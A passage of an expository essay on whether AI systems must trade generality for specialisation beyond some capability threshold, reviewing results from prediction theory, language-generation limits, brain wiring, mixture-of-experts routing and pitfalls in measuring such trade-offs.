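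In theory, a perfect generalist exists for pure prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and favours the short ones. It rapidly learns to predict any sequence that a computer can generate, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how close a program that computers can run could come to matching it.

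Legg's predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$. The argument is short:

1. Take any predictor $p$ and write a program that runs $p$ to get its next guess and then outputs the opposite symbol. On the resulting sequence, $p$ is wrong every time.
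2. This program consists of $p$ plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than $p$.
3. If $p$ were much simpler than $n$, the sequence would also have a complexity below $n$, and $p$ would have to be able to learn it.
4. But $p$ never gets it right, so $p$ cannot be much simpler than $n$.

For any specialist, the same trick produces a sequence that the specialist fails to learn. Another predictor can easily learn the sequence that $p$ fails to learn, because it can store the program that generates that sequence. So no predictor that a computer can run is best on every sequence.

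Legg also showed that a general predictor need not be much longer than this minimum. Leaving aside a fixed constant, a predictor for every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 needs between 1,000 and about 1,021 bits, and one for every sequence up to 2,000 needs between 2,000 and about 2,023. The length grows by roughly one bit for each extra bit of complexity, without a jump at any level. A separate specialist for each sequence would soon take up astronomically more space, because each extra bit roughly doubles the number of programs whose output a general predictor has to cover.

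A predictor also doesn't have to give up one sequence to learn another. An engineer can combine any two predictors into a third that follows whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, a rule that Legg uses in a related proof. If either predictor learns a sequence, the combined one learns it too, and its program is only about as long as the other two together. The strict form is therefore false in this setting. The weak form is partly right, because a broader predictor does need a longer program, but this is true at every level of ability, not just past a certain point.

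A short program may also be unusably slow. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th symbol, for all large enough $n$, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. The sequences this leaves out are practically impossible to compute. But after seeing 50 symbols, the predictor may need about $2^{102}$ steps, or $5 \times 10^{30}$, to guess the next one. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would take about 160,000 years. Legg adds that the argument from contrary sequences also applies to measures of complexity that include time or memory, so very general predictors must be complex on those measures too.

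The one real threshold in the paper limits what mathematicians can prove, and a predictor would not get worse at anything by crossing it. Above some value of $n$, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms, there are predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, but nobody can prove that any particular predictor is one of them. Researchers would have to look for very general predictors by experiment.

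### Only valid text, or all of it?

Some theorems do show that two desirable qualities conflict. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies programs that see examples of valid text and then have to generate more. Ideally, such a program would never produce invalid text (a hallucination) and would be able to produce every valid text it hasn't seen. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, since a program can avoid hallucinating by only ever repeating one valid sentence, or cover all valid text by being able to output any text.

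A made-up example shows why the aims conflict. Suppose the "texts" are whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or only the even numbers and the odd numbers up to some unknown limit are. A program has seen many even numbers and the odd numbers up to 99. If it outputs 101, it may be wrong. If it waits to see each odd number before outputting it, it will never cover everything in the case where all numbers are valid. More examples don't help, because the limit might always be just above the highest odd number seen so far.

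Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no generator in a broad class can achieve both aims, however many examples it sees, if no learner could tell the candidate languages apart using valid examples alone. Most interesting lists of candidate languages meet this condition. The class includes today's language models, because it covers anything that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If such a generator achieved both aims, its possible outputs would match the target language, and a learner could use them to identify it, which contradicts the condition. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently studied the same trade-off in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* and, according to Kalavasis and colleagues, found a list for which no generator of any kind can achieve both aims.

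The conflict is much milder if breadth does not have to be complete. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put the valid strings in order and measured what share of them a generator covers in the long run. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), their first algorithm guaranteed a share of at least one-eighth while eventually producing only valid text. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) established that the best possible guarantee is one half. The generator can't be sure of more because it produces one string for each example it sees, and whoever supplies the examples can use up about half of the strings first. With three outputs per example, the best possible guarantee rises to three-quarters.

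An average can conceal gaps, however. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for some lists, every generator that eventually stays valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language almost empty. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, go further by arranging strings on a grid with two or more dimensions, which might represent properties such as topic and style. They measure how well a generator covers the worst-served large regions, and construct a family of languages with one special member. One generator can guarantee a coverage of at least 1/4 if the special language is the target, and a different one can guarantee at least 1/2 if any other language is. But if a single generator guarantees $x$ for the special language and $y$ for each of the others, then

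$$x + y \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A generator that guarantees 1/2 on the other languages can therefore guarantee nothing on the special one. Roughly, the special language and the others need coverage in different directions across the grid, and each output helps in only one. Unlimited computation would not change this. The trade-off is the same as in the toy model at $c = 1$, where each point gained in one skill is a point lost in the other.

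Of these results, this one comes closest to the strict form. But the generator is limited by missing information rather than by intelligence. The target is always a single language, and if someone told the system whether that language was the special one, the system could pick the right generator and do as well as possible in either case. Kleinberg and Wei also identify a large class of languages for which one generator can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 on every target, provided the measure ignores regions with very few valid strings.

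Information also removes the original conflict between validity and breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a program can achieve both for every countable list of languages if it is given examples of invalid text as well. In the example with whole numbers, it could treat every number as valid until someone labels one invalid, then work out the limit as more labels arrive. They suggest that human feedback after the initial training gives language models similar information. The strict form therefore doesn't hold here if labelled mistakes count as a resource. There is no sign of a threshold either, because the conflict depends on which examples the program is given, not on how capable it is.

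### What would a proof of a threshold need?

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts impossibility theorems into five groups: limits on deduction, on induction, on telling apart systems that produce the same data, on satisfying several criteria at once, and on what is feasible with finite memory and computing power. The no free lunch theorems belong to the induction group. The group on several criteria includes Arrow's theorem about voting systems and results on fairness, clustering and population ethics, but no theorem showing a trade-off between skills. This is only weak evidence that no such theorem exists, because the survey left out many machine-learning results as too narrow and is older than the work on valid text.

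Proving that there is a threshold would require a counterpart to the toy model's limit on the shared core, a point beyond which added resources no longer serve every ability. The no free lunch theorems leave out compute, and Kleinberg and Wei place no limit on it. Legg shows that greater breadth has greater requirements, but these rise at a constant rate. Limits on memory and computing power look more promising, since wiring and signal delay may grow faster than the system itself.

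## Must larger systems divide into specialised parts?

If every unit in a network links directly to every other, the number of links grows faster than the number of units. A network of $n$ units needs $n(n-1)$ one-way links, so ten units need 90 and a thousand need 999,000. A very large network must therefore leave out most of these links. Some neuroscientists think this makes large brains more likely to divide into specialised parts. Their argument is the nearest scientific precedent for the idea that generality becomes difficult above a certain size.

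### Wiring and delay in brains

Ringo's model in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size* (1991) suggests that larger brains must have lower percent connectedness, the fraction of a brain's cells with which any one cell communicates directly. If this fraction stayed the same as brains got bigger, wiring would take up a large part of the extra volume, and the longer nerve fibres would slow the brain's computations. Ringo inferred that larger brains "may tend to show more specialization".

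Suppose a brain has 1,000 neurons and each links to 100 others, so connectedness is about 10%. A brain with 10,000 neurons would need 1,000 links per neuron to stay at 10%, or 10 million links in total, compared with 100,000 in the smaller brain. If each neuron made only 200 links, the total would be 2 million and connectedness would drop to 2%. Connectedness falls gradually as brains grow, and no particular size marks the point where specialisation begins.

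Signal delay comes closer to providing such a point. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo, Doty, Demeter and Simard estimated that an average-sized fibre between the temporal lobes takes over 25 milliseconds to carry a signal from one human hemisphere to the other. A single crossing may not matter, but a computation that needed ten in a row would spend at least a quarter of a second on them. They conjectured that brains avoid this delay by handling each fast, finely detailed task within one hemisphere. If overlapping tasks are grouped in the same hemisphere, each hemisphere ends up with its own specialities. They predicted that elephants, whales and dolphins, which also have large brains, would show strong hemispheric specialisation.

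On this account, a task can use both hemispheres as long as signals can cross between them in time, and must move to one hemisphere once the brain is too big for that. Because tasks differ in how quickly they must be done, they would move one by one as brains grew, starting with the most urgent, and slow tasks might never need to move.

Later anatomical evidence mostly concerns the wiring. Hänggi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, tested the idea within a single species. According to a summary on the blog Science Over a Cuppa (2014), they studied 138 healthy people and found that larger brains had smaller tracts between the hemispheres relative to those within each hemisphere, as Ringo's argument predicts. This doesn't show that the hemispheres of larger-brained people divide the work more sharply, or that these people are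 worse at anything.

Connections per neuron can rise while percent connectedness falls, as they do in the example above when each neuron goes from 100 links to 200. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Eliot Bush interpreted the disproportionate growth of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) in large brains as a sign that each neuron there has more connections. That interpretation is compatible with falling percent connectedness and contradicts only the stronger claim that big brains add no connections per neuron. Bush also found that frontal cortex grows faster relative to the rest of the neocortex in primates than in carnivores, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how a brain divides its space.

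### Sharing and multitasking

Even when wiring takes few resources, parts of a system can interfere with each other. People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't plan a grocery list while doing long multiplication in their heads. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021), in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, attribute this kind of limit to shared representations. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as the colour red, and several tasks can use the same one. Sharing speeds up learning, because a new task can reuse what the network has already learned, but tasks that share a representation can interfere when the network does them at once. An earlier version of the paper, *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), credits Musslick, Cohen and colleagues with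 showing that networks face a direct trade-off between learning speed and multitasking.

A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the problem. Its inputs are a printed word and the colour of the ink, and it can respond by voice or by hand. If its builders train it to read the word aloud and to press a button that matches the ink, it can do both tasks at once because they share neither an input nor an output.

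Now the builders add a third task, naming the ink colour aloud. This clashes with reading, because both tasks use the voice, and with button-pressing, because both use the colour. The two original tasks now also clash with each other. If the word is "green" and the ink is red, attending to the ink to press the right button also activates the new link from colour to voice. The voice output then receives "red" from the ink and "green" from the word. The network could previously do two tasks at once but can now safely do only one at a time, although it may still do each of the three perfectly well by itself.

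Petri and colleagues tested this reasoning on 400 small trained networks, each with between 4 and 30 tasks. They fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input shared as much as possible. They then used the pattern of clashes to calculate the largest set of tasks each network should be able to do at once. Accuracy dropped as soon as a network attempted more tasks than that.

The largest compatible set grows in proportion to the size of the network, which sounds encouraging. But it consists of a few carefully chosen tasks, and the world rarely presents tasks in compatible sets. Let $q$ be roughly the chance that two randomly chosen tasks clash. A random set of $m$ tasks contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that none of them clash is about

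$$P = (1-q)^{m(m-1)/2}$$

With $q = 0.2$, the chance is 80% for two tasks, 26% for four and 4% for six. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so a network ten times as large is no better at random combinations if the share of clashing pairs stays the same. If a network gets credit only when every task in the set succeeds, the average number of successful tasks, $m \times P$, peaks at 1.6 with two tasks and then declines. If partial success counts, attempting more tasks helps, but less than proportionally.

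Much depends on the assumption that the share of clashes stays constant. With $q = 0.02$, six random tasks have a 74% chance of being compatible. Petri and colleagues also tried fixing the average number of clashes per task, so that the share falls as the network grows, and report that capacity then depends weakly on size. *A graph-theoretic approach to multitasking* (Alon and colleagues, 2017) proved that multitasking capacity trades off against the average number of links per unit in any architecture, and also found that networks with a random-like pattern of links can multitask well.

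These results limit what a network can do at once, but not how many skills it can have or how good it can be at each. A person who can't multiply while planning a grocery list can do one and then the other. AI developers can also run several copies of one trained model, each on a different task. The extra compute is the kind of drawback the weak form describes, but no copy has to give up a skill. The results also aren't evidence of a threshold of intelligence, since a network with just three tasks already has the problem.

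### What the experts in a language model do

Language models let researchers inspect the division of labour directly. In a *dense* model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model instead contains many smaller networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe how a typical layer of such a model works:

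1. The layer receives a list of numbers, $x$, that represents the token in its context.
2. A small component, the router, multiplies $x$ by a table of learned weights to get a score for each expert. It converts the scores into proportions $g_i(x)$ that add up to 1.
3. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest proportions and skips the rest.
4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output, $E_i(x)$, by that expert's proportion and adds up the results:

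$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $T$ is the set of chosen experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so a token passes through different experts in each one.

Mixture-of-experts models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion, or 9%, are active for any one token. The next token may need different experts, and so a different set of parameters. The model is one of six that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*.

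The router and the experts learn together how to divide the work during training, usually with a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same few experts. Nobody assigns each expert a subject such as medicine or law, though the name suggests this. By 2025, researchers disagreed about how the work is divided. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) reported experts for broad subjects, while other researchers found that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to grammar. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts. They found that experts tend to do small, specific jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and concluded that both earlier views were partly wrong.

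Lasy and colleagues found that a single expert does many unrelated jobs. For each expert, they took the 20 features (patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts) that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. The features of an expert in one subject would all fall into one group, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 17. In the two models tested, the average was about 11 groups. They suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert with little interference because they seldom occur together. If so, keeping similar topics apart can matter more than keeping different ones apart.

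Some experts also seem to be used for nearly everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted a 57-subject exam benchmark into nine fields and recorded which experts three models used. A small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing in every field. For a pair of fields, about 87% of the experts that were among the most used in either field were among the most used in both. The committee seemed to handle reasoning structure and grammar, while less-used experts supplied subject knowledge.

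That overlap may exaggerate how much the fields share. Wang, Xu and colleagues generally recorded the routing at the last token of each input, and the questions were all multiple-choice, so the last tokens may have looked alike whatever the subject. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons (individual units inside the experts) that contributed most to multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% on average with those that contributed most to free text, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format.

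Routing also depends on context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that tokens with similar lists of numbers go to similar experts, because the router receives only $x$. When they put the word "apple" into everyday text and into computer code, the two uses shared many experts in the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and fewer in later layers. They doubt that people can make much sense of the routing patterns.

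Zhou and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by looking at neurons instead of whole experts. In each layer, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to a subject such as mathematics or medicine. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different subjects shared 15–24%. Chance would give about 6%. Switching off a subject's top neurons confirmed that the model relied on them. A minority of experts held most of the neurons specific to a given subject, but these experts worked on other subjects too, so the models' specialised parts don't correspond to whole experts.

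These findings are less certain than the precise percentages make them look. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), researchers can check for specialisation in artificial data, where they know the correct groups in advance, but it remains hard to measure in models trained on real text. A model might divide its work neatly into categories that people have no names for.

### From the parts to the whole

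These findings support Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialised parts, but the model as a whole is still general, just as a person with specialised hemispheres can both talk and find the way home. Dividing a model into parts also helps it stay broad, because builders can add parameters for more subjects without running all of them on every token.

The extra parameters still take up memory, and skills may still compete for them during training, so the weak form could hold for the whole model. However, some evidence suggests that current models have spare capacity. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from the experts in six models, choosing them to protect performance in every subject, and the models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average. The small loss shows that the spare capacity is limited.

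Specialised parts would strain the whole system if coordinating them took too much effort. In a made-up example, each part of a system handles one skill and has 10 units of effort. Maintaining a link to another part uses 1 unit. In one design, every part is linked to every other. In another, the parts communicate only through a coordinator, which takes 2 units from each part, one for its own messages and one for the coordinator's replies.

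| Number of parts | Effort left per part, all linked | Total left, all linked | Effort left per part, with coordinator | Total left, with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 8 | 48 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 56 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 88 |

With direct links, adding a seventh skill takes effort from the other six, and adding an eleventh would leave no effort for any skill. A builder who wanted the system to do a few things very well would have to limit its number of skills. With a coordinator, the parts keep the same 8 units of effort however many skills the builder adds.

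More resources would still help the design with direct links. If each of the seven parts had 20 units, it would have 14 left instead of 4, so all seven skills could improve together, as the weak form allows. The strict form would hold only if coordination used up every added unit, for example because larger parts had to exchange correspondingly more information.

Mixture-of-experts layers are much closer to the design with a coordinator. The experts in a layer don't exchange messages, and the router's table has one row of weights per expert, so doubling the number of experts only doubles the table. When the experts are on different chips, moving tokens between them takes time, but the layer still doesn't need a link between every pair of experts. Brains also leave most pairs of neurons unconnected.

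Sparse links work less well for tasks that no single part can do alone. The delay between brain hemispheres is tolerable for one exchange but too long for many, and the same could be true of an AI system whose parts had to exchange information at every step. Its ability to combine skills would then suffer first. The system might be excellent at chemistry and at patent law, yet poor at a patent dispute in which each legal argument depends on a new chemical calculation. The limit would depend on the deadline, because with enough time the parts could exchange as many messages as the case required.

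## What would a threshold look like in measurements?

Finite budgets, interference and slow links between parts are all reasons to expect trade-offs in large systems, but no theory yet gives the level at which generality should start to fail. To find it, researchers would have to measure how the performance gap between specialists and generalists changes as systems grow, because a gap at one level of compute could reflect either a constant trade-off or a threshold.

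### Four hypotheses and their predictions

The predictions below assume that builders use their compute well, so that systems sit on or near the capability frontier.

| Hypothesis | All-round progress per unit of compute | Specialist premium as compute grows | Correlation between skills among systems with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | Every unit helps every skill, at all levels | Stays at 1 | Never negative |
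| Constant trade-off | Skills divide each unit in the same way at all levels | Stays at one value above 1 | Equally negative at all levels |
| Threshold, weak form | Drops at the threshold but stays above zero | About 1 up to the threshold, then higher but finite | Turns negative above the threshold |
| Threshold, strict form | Falls to zero at the threshold | About 1 up to the threshold, then no generalist of any size can match the specialist | Turns negative above the threshold, even if researchers pool systems with different budgets |

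All-round progress is the easiest of these to check, but a slowdown is weak evidence of a threshold on its own, because progress can also slow when the remaining problems are harder for specialists and generalists alike. The specialist premium accounts for this by comparing a specialist and a generalist on the same problems.

The correlations help distinguish the two forms of the threshold. When $c = 1$ in the toy model, the two skills of any system above the threshold add up to 120 whatever its budget, so a system that is better at one is always worse at the other. When $c = 0$, a system with a larger budget can be better at both, and pooling systems with different budgets can make the correlation positive.

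### The specialist premium test

To measure the premium, researchers train a specialist with a known amount of compute, record its score in its own domain, and then look for the amount of compute at which a generalist gets the same score. The premium is the generalist's compute divided by the specialist's. They repeat this at several levels of compute, as in this invented example:

| Specialist's compute | Matching generalist, case A | Premium, case A | Matching generalist, case B | Premium, case B |
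|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 16,000 | 16 |

In case A, the trade-off is constant. Half of the generalist's compute does nothing for its performance in this domain, whatever its size. In case B, the generalist needs no extra compute to match the two smaller specialists but much more to match a larger one, as we would expect if there were a threshold.

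Whether the premium changes with level matters more than its size. A generalist that divided its training equally among 50 unrelated domains would have a premium of about 50 at every level, without any threshold. The list of domains also has to stay fixed, because giving larger generalists more subjects to learn would raise the premium even without a threshold.

A threshold can be less dramatic than in case B, where the competition between skills keeps getting worse. With $c = 0$, the toy model gives premiums of 1, 1, 1.9 and 1.99 for specialists with budgets of 6, 60, 600 and 6,000. The premium rises once and then levels off just below 2, because by then almost all of the generalist's budget goes on private training, half of it for the other skill.

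Neither pattern would establish the strict form, in which no generalist, however large, can match the specialist. Researchers who stopped at 10,000 units in case B would know only that the last premium was above 10. To support the strict form, they would also have to show that the generalist had stopped improving at some skill despite further growth, that a specialist could still improve at it, and that the generalist could improve at it only by getting worse at something else.

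The premium can also be below 1 if practice in other domains helps. For example, learning to program might make a model better at mathematics. The premium can also fall as systems grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) write in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that abilities have to compete in small models, whose capacity is limited, while sufficiently large ones may learn them all. If they are right, a series such as 4, 2, 1, 1, which is the reverse of the threshold claim, is more likely than case B.

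### Matched systems and breakpoints

A good experiment would train specialists and generalists at many levels of compute, with the same architecture, training method and data quality, and give them the same tests. The generalists would need a wider range of compute than the specialists, as case B shows.

The researchers would then fit two kinds of curve to the premiums. A *breakpoint model* has a bend at some level of compute. If $P$ is the premium and $x$ is the number of tenfold steps above the smallest specialist, a simple version is

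$$\log_2 P = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } x \le x_0 \\ a + b\,(x - x_0) & \text{if } x > x_0 \end{cases}$$

where $x_0$ is the breakpoint, $a$ is the level before it and $b$ is the slope after it. The rival is a smooth curve, which represents a trade-off that gets gradually worse without any special point. Psychologists have used breakpoint models in a similar way on human test scores.

The two are hard to tell apart. The breakpoint model fits case B perfectly, with $x_0 = 1$ and $b = 2$. But the best-fitting quadratic curve gives premiums of about 0.9, 1.2, 3.2 and 17, all within 25% of the true 1, 1, 4 and 16. Measurement errors of that size would hide the difference. Both curves also have three adjustable numbers, which is far too many for four data points. Another tenfold step would help a lot, since the breakpoint model predicts a premium of 64 there and the quadratic predicts about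 180, but the generalist would need at least 640,000 units of compute. Adding several levels of compute around the suspected bend would take less compute. Naming the suspected bend in advance also helps, because someone who tries every possible breakpoint will often find one that fits random noise.

Some of this noise comes from training itself. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They tested whether the models could add numbers longer than any they had practised on. At many sizes, the runs fell into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see performance jump suddenly or climb steadily, depending on the seeds. No run succeeded below a minimum size, but above it the chance of success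 rose gradually.

In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size, while the average among successful runs kept rising. Someone who saw only the overall average might conclude that making the models larger had removed an ability, when in fact fewer runs had learned it. So the experiment needs several runs at each level of compute, and the researchers should report the distribution of results as well as the average.

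Comparing models that companies have already released would be cheaper, but these models differ in data, training methods and much else besides compute, and a company that is good at one part of the job tends to be good at others. Research on birds shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. Winder, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 results from experiments with 20 from observational studies. Birds that naturally laid more eggs were more likely to survive, but when experimenters added chicks to a nest, the parents were less likely to survive. The two effects were similar in size. As with the burying beetles, differences between individuals in the observational studies probably hid the harm of raising more chicks.

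The bird results also look a little like a threshold. Winder and colleagues suggest that extra chicks harm parents very little until the brood exceeds the normal range for the species. This is an interpretation, because they did not test whether the harm increases more steeply beyond that range. In AI, training matched systems is like adding chicks to nests, while comparing released models is like counting eggs.

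### Acquisition and allocation

In 1986, the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong worked out when a trade-off will be invisible in this way. Their model separates *acquisition*, how much of a resource each individual obtains, from *allocation*, how the individual divides it. For example, two systems might have a budget of 10 and two others a budget of 100. In each pair, one system splits its budget 40:60 between two skills and the other splits it 60:40.

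| Budget | Split | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40:60 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 60:40 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 40:60 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 60:40 | 60 | 40 |

Within each budget, the correlation between the skills is −1, because raising one skill by a point lowers the other by a point. Across all four systems, the correlation is about 0.82, so anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the two skills rise together.

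The result depends on which varies more, the budgets or the splits. If the average split is even and the split is unrelated to the budget, the covariance of the two skills (which has the same sign as their correlation) is

$$\text{cov} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_a^2\,(\mu_B^2 + \sigma_B^2)$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the mean and variance of the budgets, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the share that goes to skill 1. In the example, the first term is about 506 and the second about 51, so the differences in budget easily win. Bliard, Martin and colleagues, in *Detecting context-dependence in the expression of life history tradeoffs*, describe this as an ecological version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when someone combines the groups.

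This is why the positive manifold doesn't refute the threshold claim, and why a change in correlations doesn't establish it. Suppose an analyst looks only at leading models, whose budgets are 90 and 100, with the same two splits. Their scores are (36, 54), (54, 36), (40, 60) and (60, 40), and the correlation is −0.87. The trade-off is as strong as before, but the budgets are now too similar to hide it. A sample confined to leading models can therefore show weaker or even negative correlations without any threshold.

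Selecting which models to test can produce a negative correlation between unrelated skills. Imagine equal numbers of models that are good at both coding and writing, at coding only, at writing only, and at neither. Across all four groups, the correlation between the two skills is zero. If nobody tests the models that are good at neither, the correlation among the rest is −0.5, because any tested model that is bad at coding must be good at writing.

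A trade-off is harder to see when there are many skills. If two skills share a fixed budget, their correlation is −1, but if ten skills share it and each varies by the same amount, the average correlation between pairs is only −1/9, about −0.11. Some pairs may even correlate positively. For example, if a developer first divides effort between technical and social skills, then splits the technical share between mathematics and coding, the models with the most technical training would tend to be better at both.

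The best check is to compare systems with equal budgets, at several budgets. Where there are too few systems for that, a statistical model can let the correlation itself depend on the conditions. Bliard and colleagues do this for wild marmots and sheep, using an equation that, with one condition $C$, amounts to

$$\operatorname{atanh} r(C) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two traits and $C$ might be the harshness of a winter. The function atanh keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. With the logarithm of compute as $C$, researchers could estimate whether the correlation between two abilities falls as systems grow. As it stands, the equation would describe a gradual change, and testing for a threshold would mean adding a breakpoint. In animals, Bliard and colleagues expect trade-offs to appear when conditions are bad, and they cite several captive species in which researchers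 found no trade-off when the animals had unlimited food. If AI systems were similar, extra resources would make trade-offs milder.

### Generality without a population

A correlation describes a group of systems and depends on who else is in the group. Researchers can instead give each system its own generality score, using the difficulty of the tasks it solves. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks at difficulty $h$ that a system gets right. Its capability $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, and its spread is

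$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. A system is perfectly general if it solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Another solves half the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do all the mathematics and none of the writing. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite, while the second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. If systems had to specialise beyond some level of capability, their generality should start to fall at that level.

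This measure doesn't depend on who else is in the sample, but it needs a scale of difficulty that works across domains, and it's not obvious how to judge whether a sonnet is as hard as an integral. The measure also has a problem at the top of the scale. A system that solves 95% of the tasks at every difficulty has a spread of only about 2.2, so it seems more general than one that solves half, mainly because it fails so few tasks. And a fall in generality would show that profiles had become more uneven, but the builders might have chosen to make them so.

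### False signs of a threshold

Saturated tests are an obvious source of error, because a system that already gets nearly everything right can't score much higher, however much it improves. If several tests saturate at about the same time, all-round progress seems to stop. If the mathematics test saturates before the coding test, the system seems to be turning into a coding specialist. Saturation also weakens correlations, since systems that all score 98% or 99% barely differ in score. It can also hide a threshold. If a specialist and a generalist both score 99%, the premium will look like 1 even if the specialist is much better at problems the test doesn't include.

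Most scores have no natural unit, even when models are still below the maximum. Going from 10% to 20% on a test may take more or less improvement than going from 80% to 90%. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this objection to two popular measures of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 50 tests into one number and has risen in fairly straight lines. The time horizon, from METR, another research organisation, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has grown exponentially. The essay argues that both measures show the same progress plotted on different vertical axes.

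If minutes were a unit of ability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all previous progress in AI, which is hard to believe. The size of the units in Epoch's index depends on an assumed S-shaped curve that links ability to test scores. A straight line with flat ends fits the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which units are right.

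A change of units can make steady progress look uneven, or hide a real change of pace. Both measures sped up in 2024. *General capability* suggests that a change of tests may explain this, because tests released from 2024 onwards tend to distinguish more sharply between models of similar ability. Progress on METR's measure sped up at about the point where models had finished its shortest tasks and moved on to a longer kind. *General capability* calls the evidence far from conclusive, and real progress may well have sped up too. A change of tests could also have the opposite effect. If the harder tests distinguished less sharply between models, steady progress would seem to slow down in every skill at once, just as it would at a threshold.

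The specialist premium has the big advantage that stretching or squashing the scores doesn't change it. To find the generalist that matches a specialist, researchers only need to know which of two systems is better, and they measure the premium in compute. However, the premium still depends on the choice of questions, and it can't show how much better a system has become.

All-or-nothing scoring creates a different kind of bend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general formula for this. A hidden score $z = a \log s + b$ rises smoothly with a system's size $s$, but the test records only whether $z$ is above a pass mark. If four systems have hidden scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the pass mark is 25, their results are fail, fail, pass, pass, so the steady improvement looks like a sudden jump.

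Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain *emergent abilities*, which seem to be missing in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. They argue that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of measure. In one of their examples, described by Quanta Magazine, larger models improve gradually at addition if the test gives credit for each correct digit.

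The same effect could produce a false threshold for specialising. Suppose that the share of digits a generalist gets right is always 4 percentage points below a specialist's, that the answers have ten digits, and that mistakes in different digits are independent. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers would show this:

| Digits right, specialist | Digits right, generalist | Answers right, specialist | Answers right, generalist |
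|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 76% | 11% | 6% |
| 95% | 91% | 60% | 39% |

The generalist seems to keep up at first and then fall far behind, although the gap per digit never changes.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, Du and colleagues also tried two measures without a pass mark, and both still began to improve faster at about that loss. One of them had improved a little before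 that point, but they argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task.

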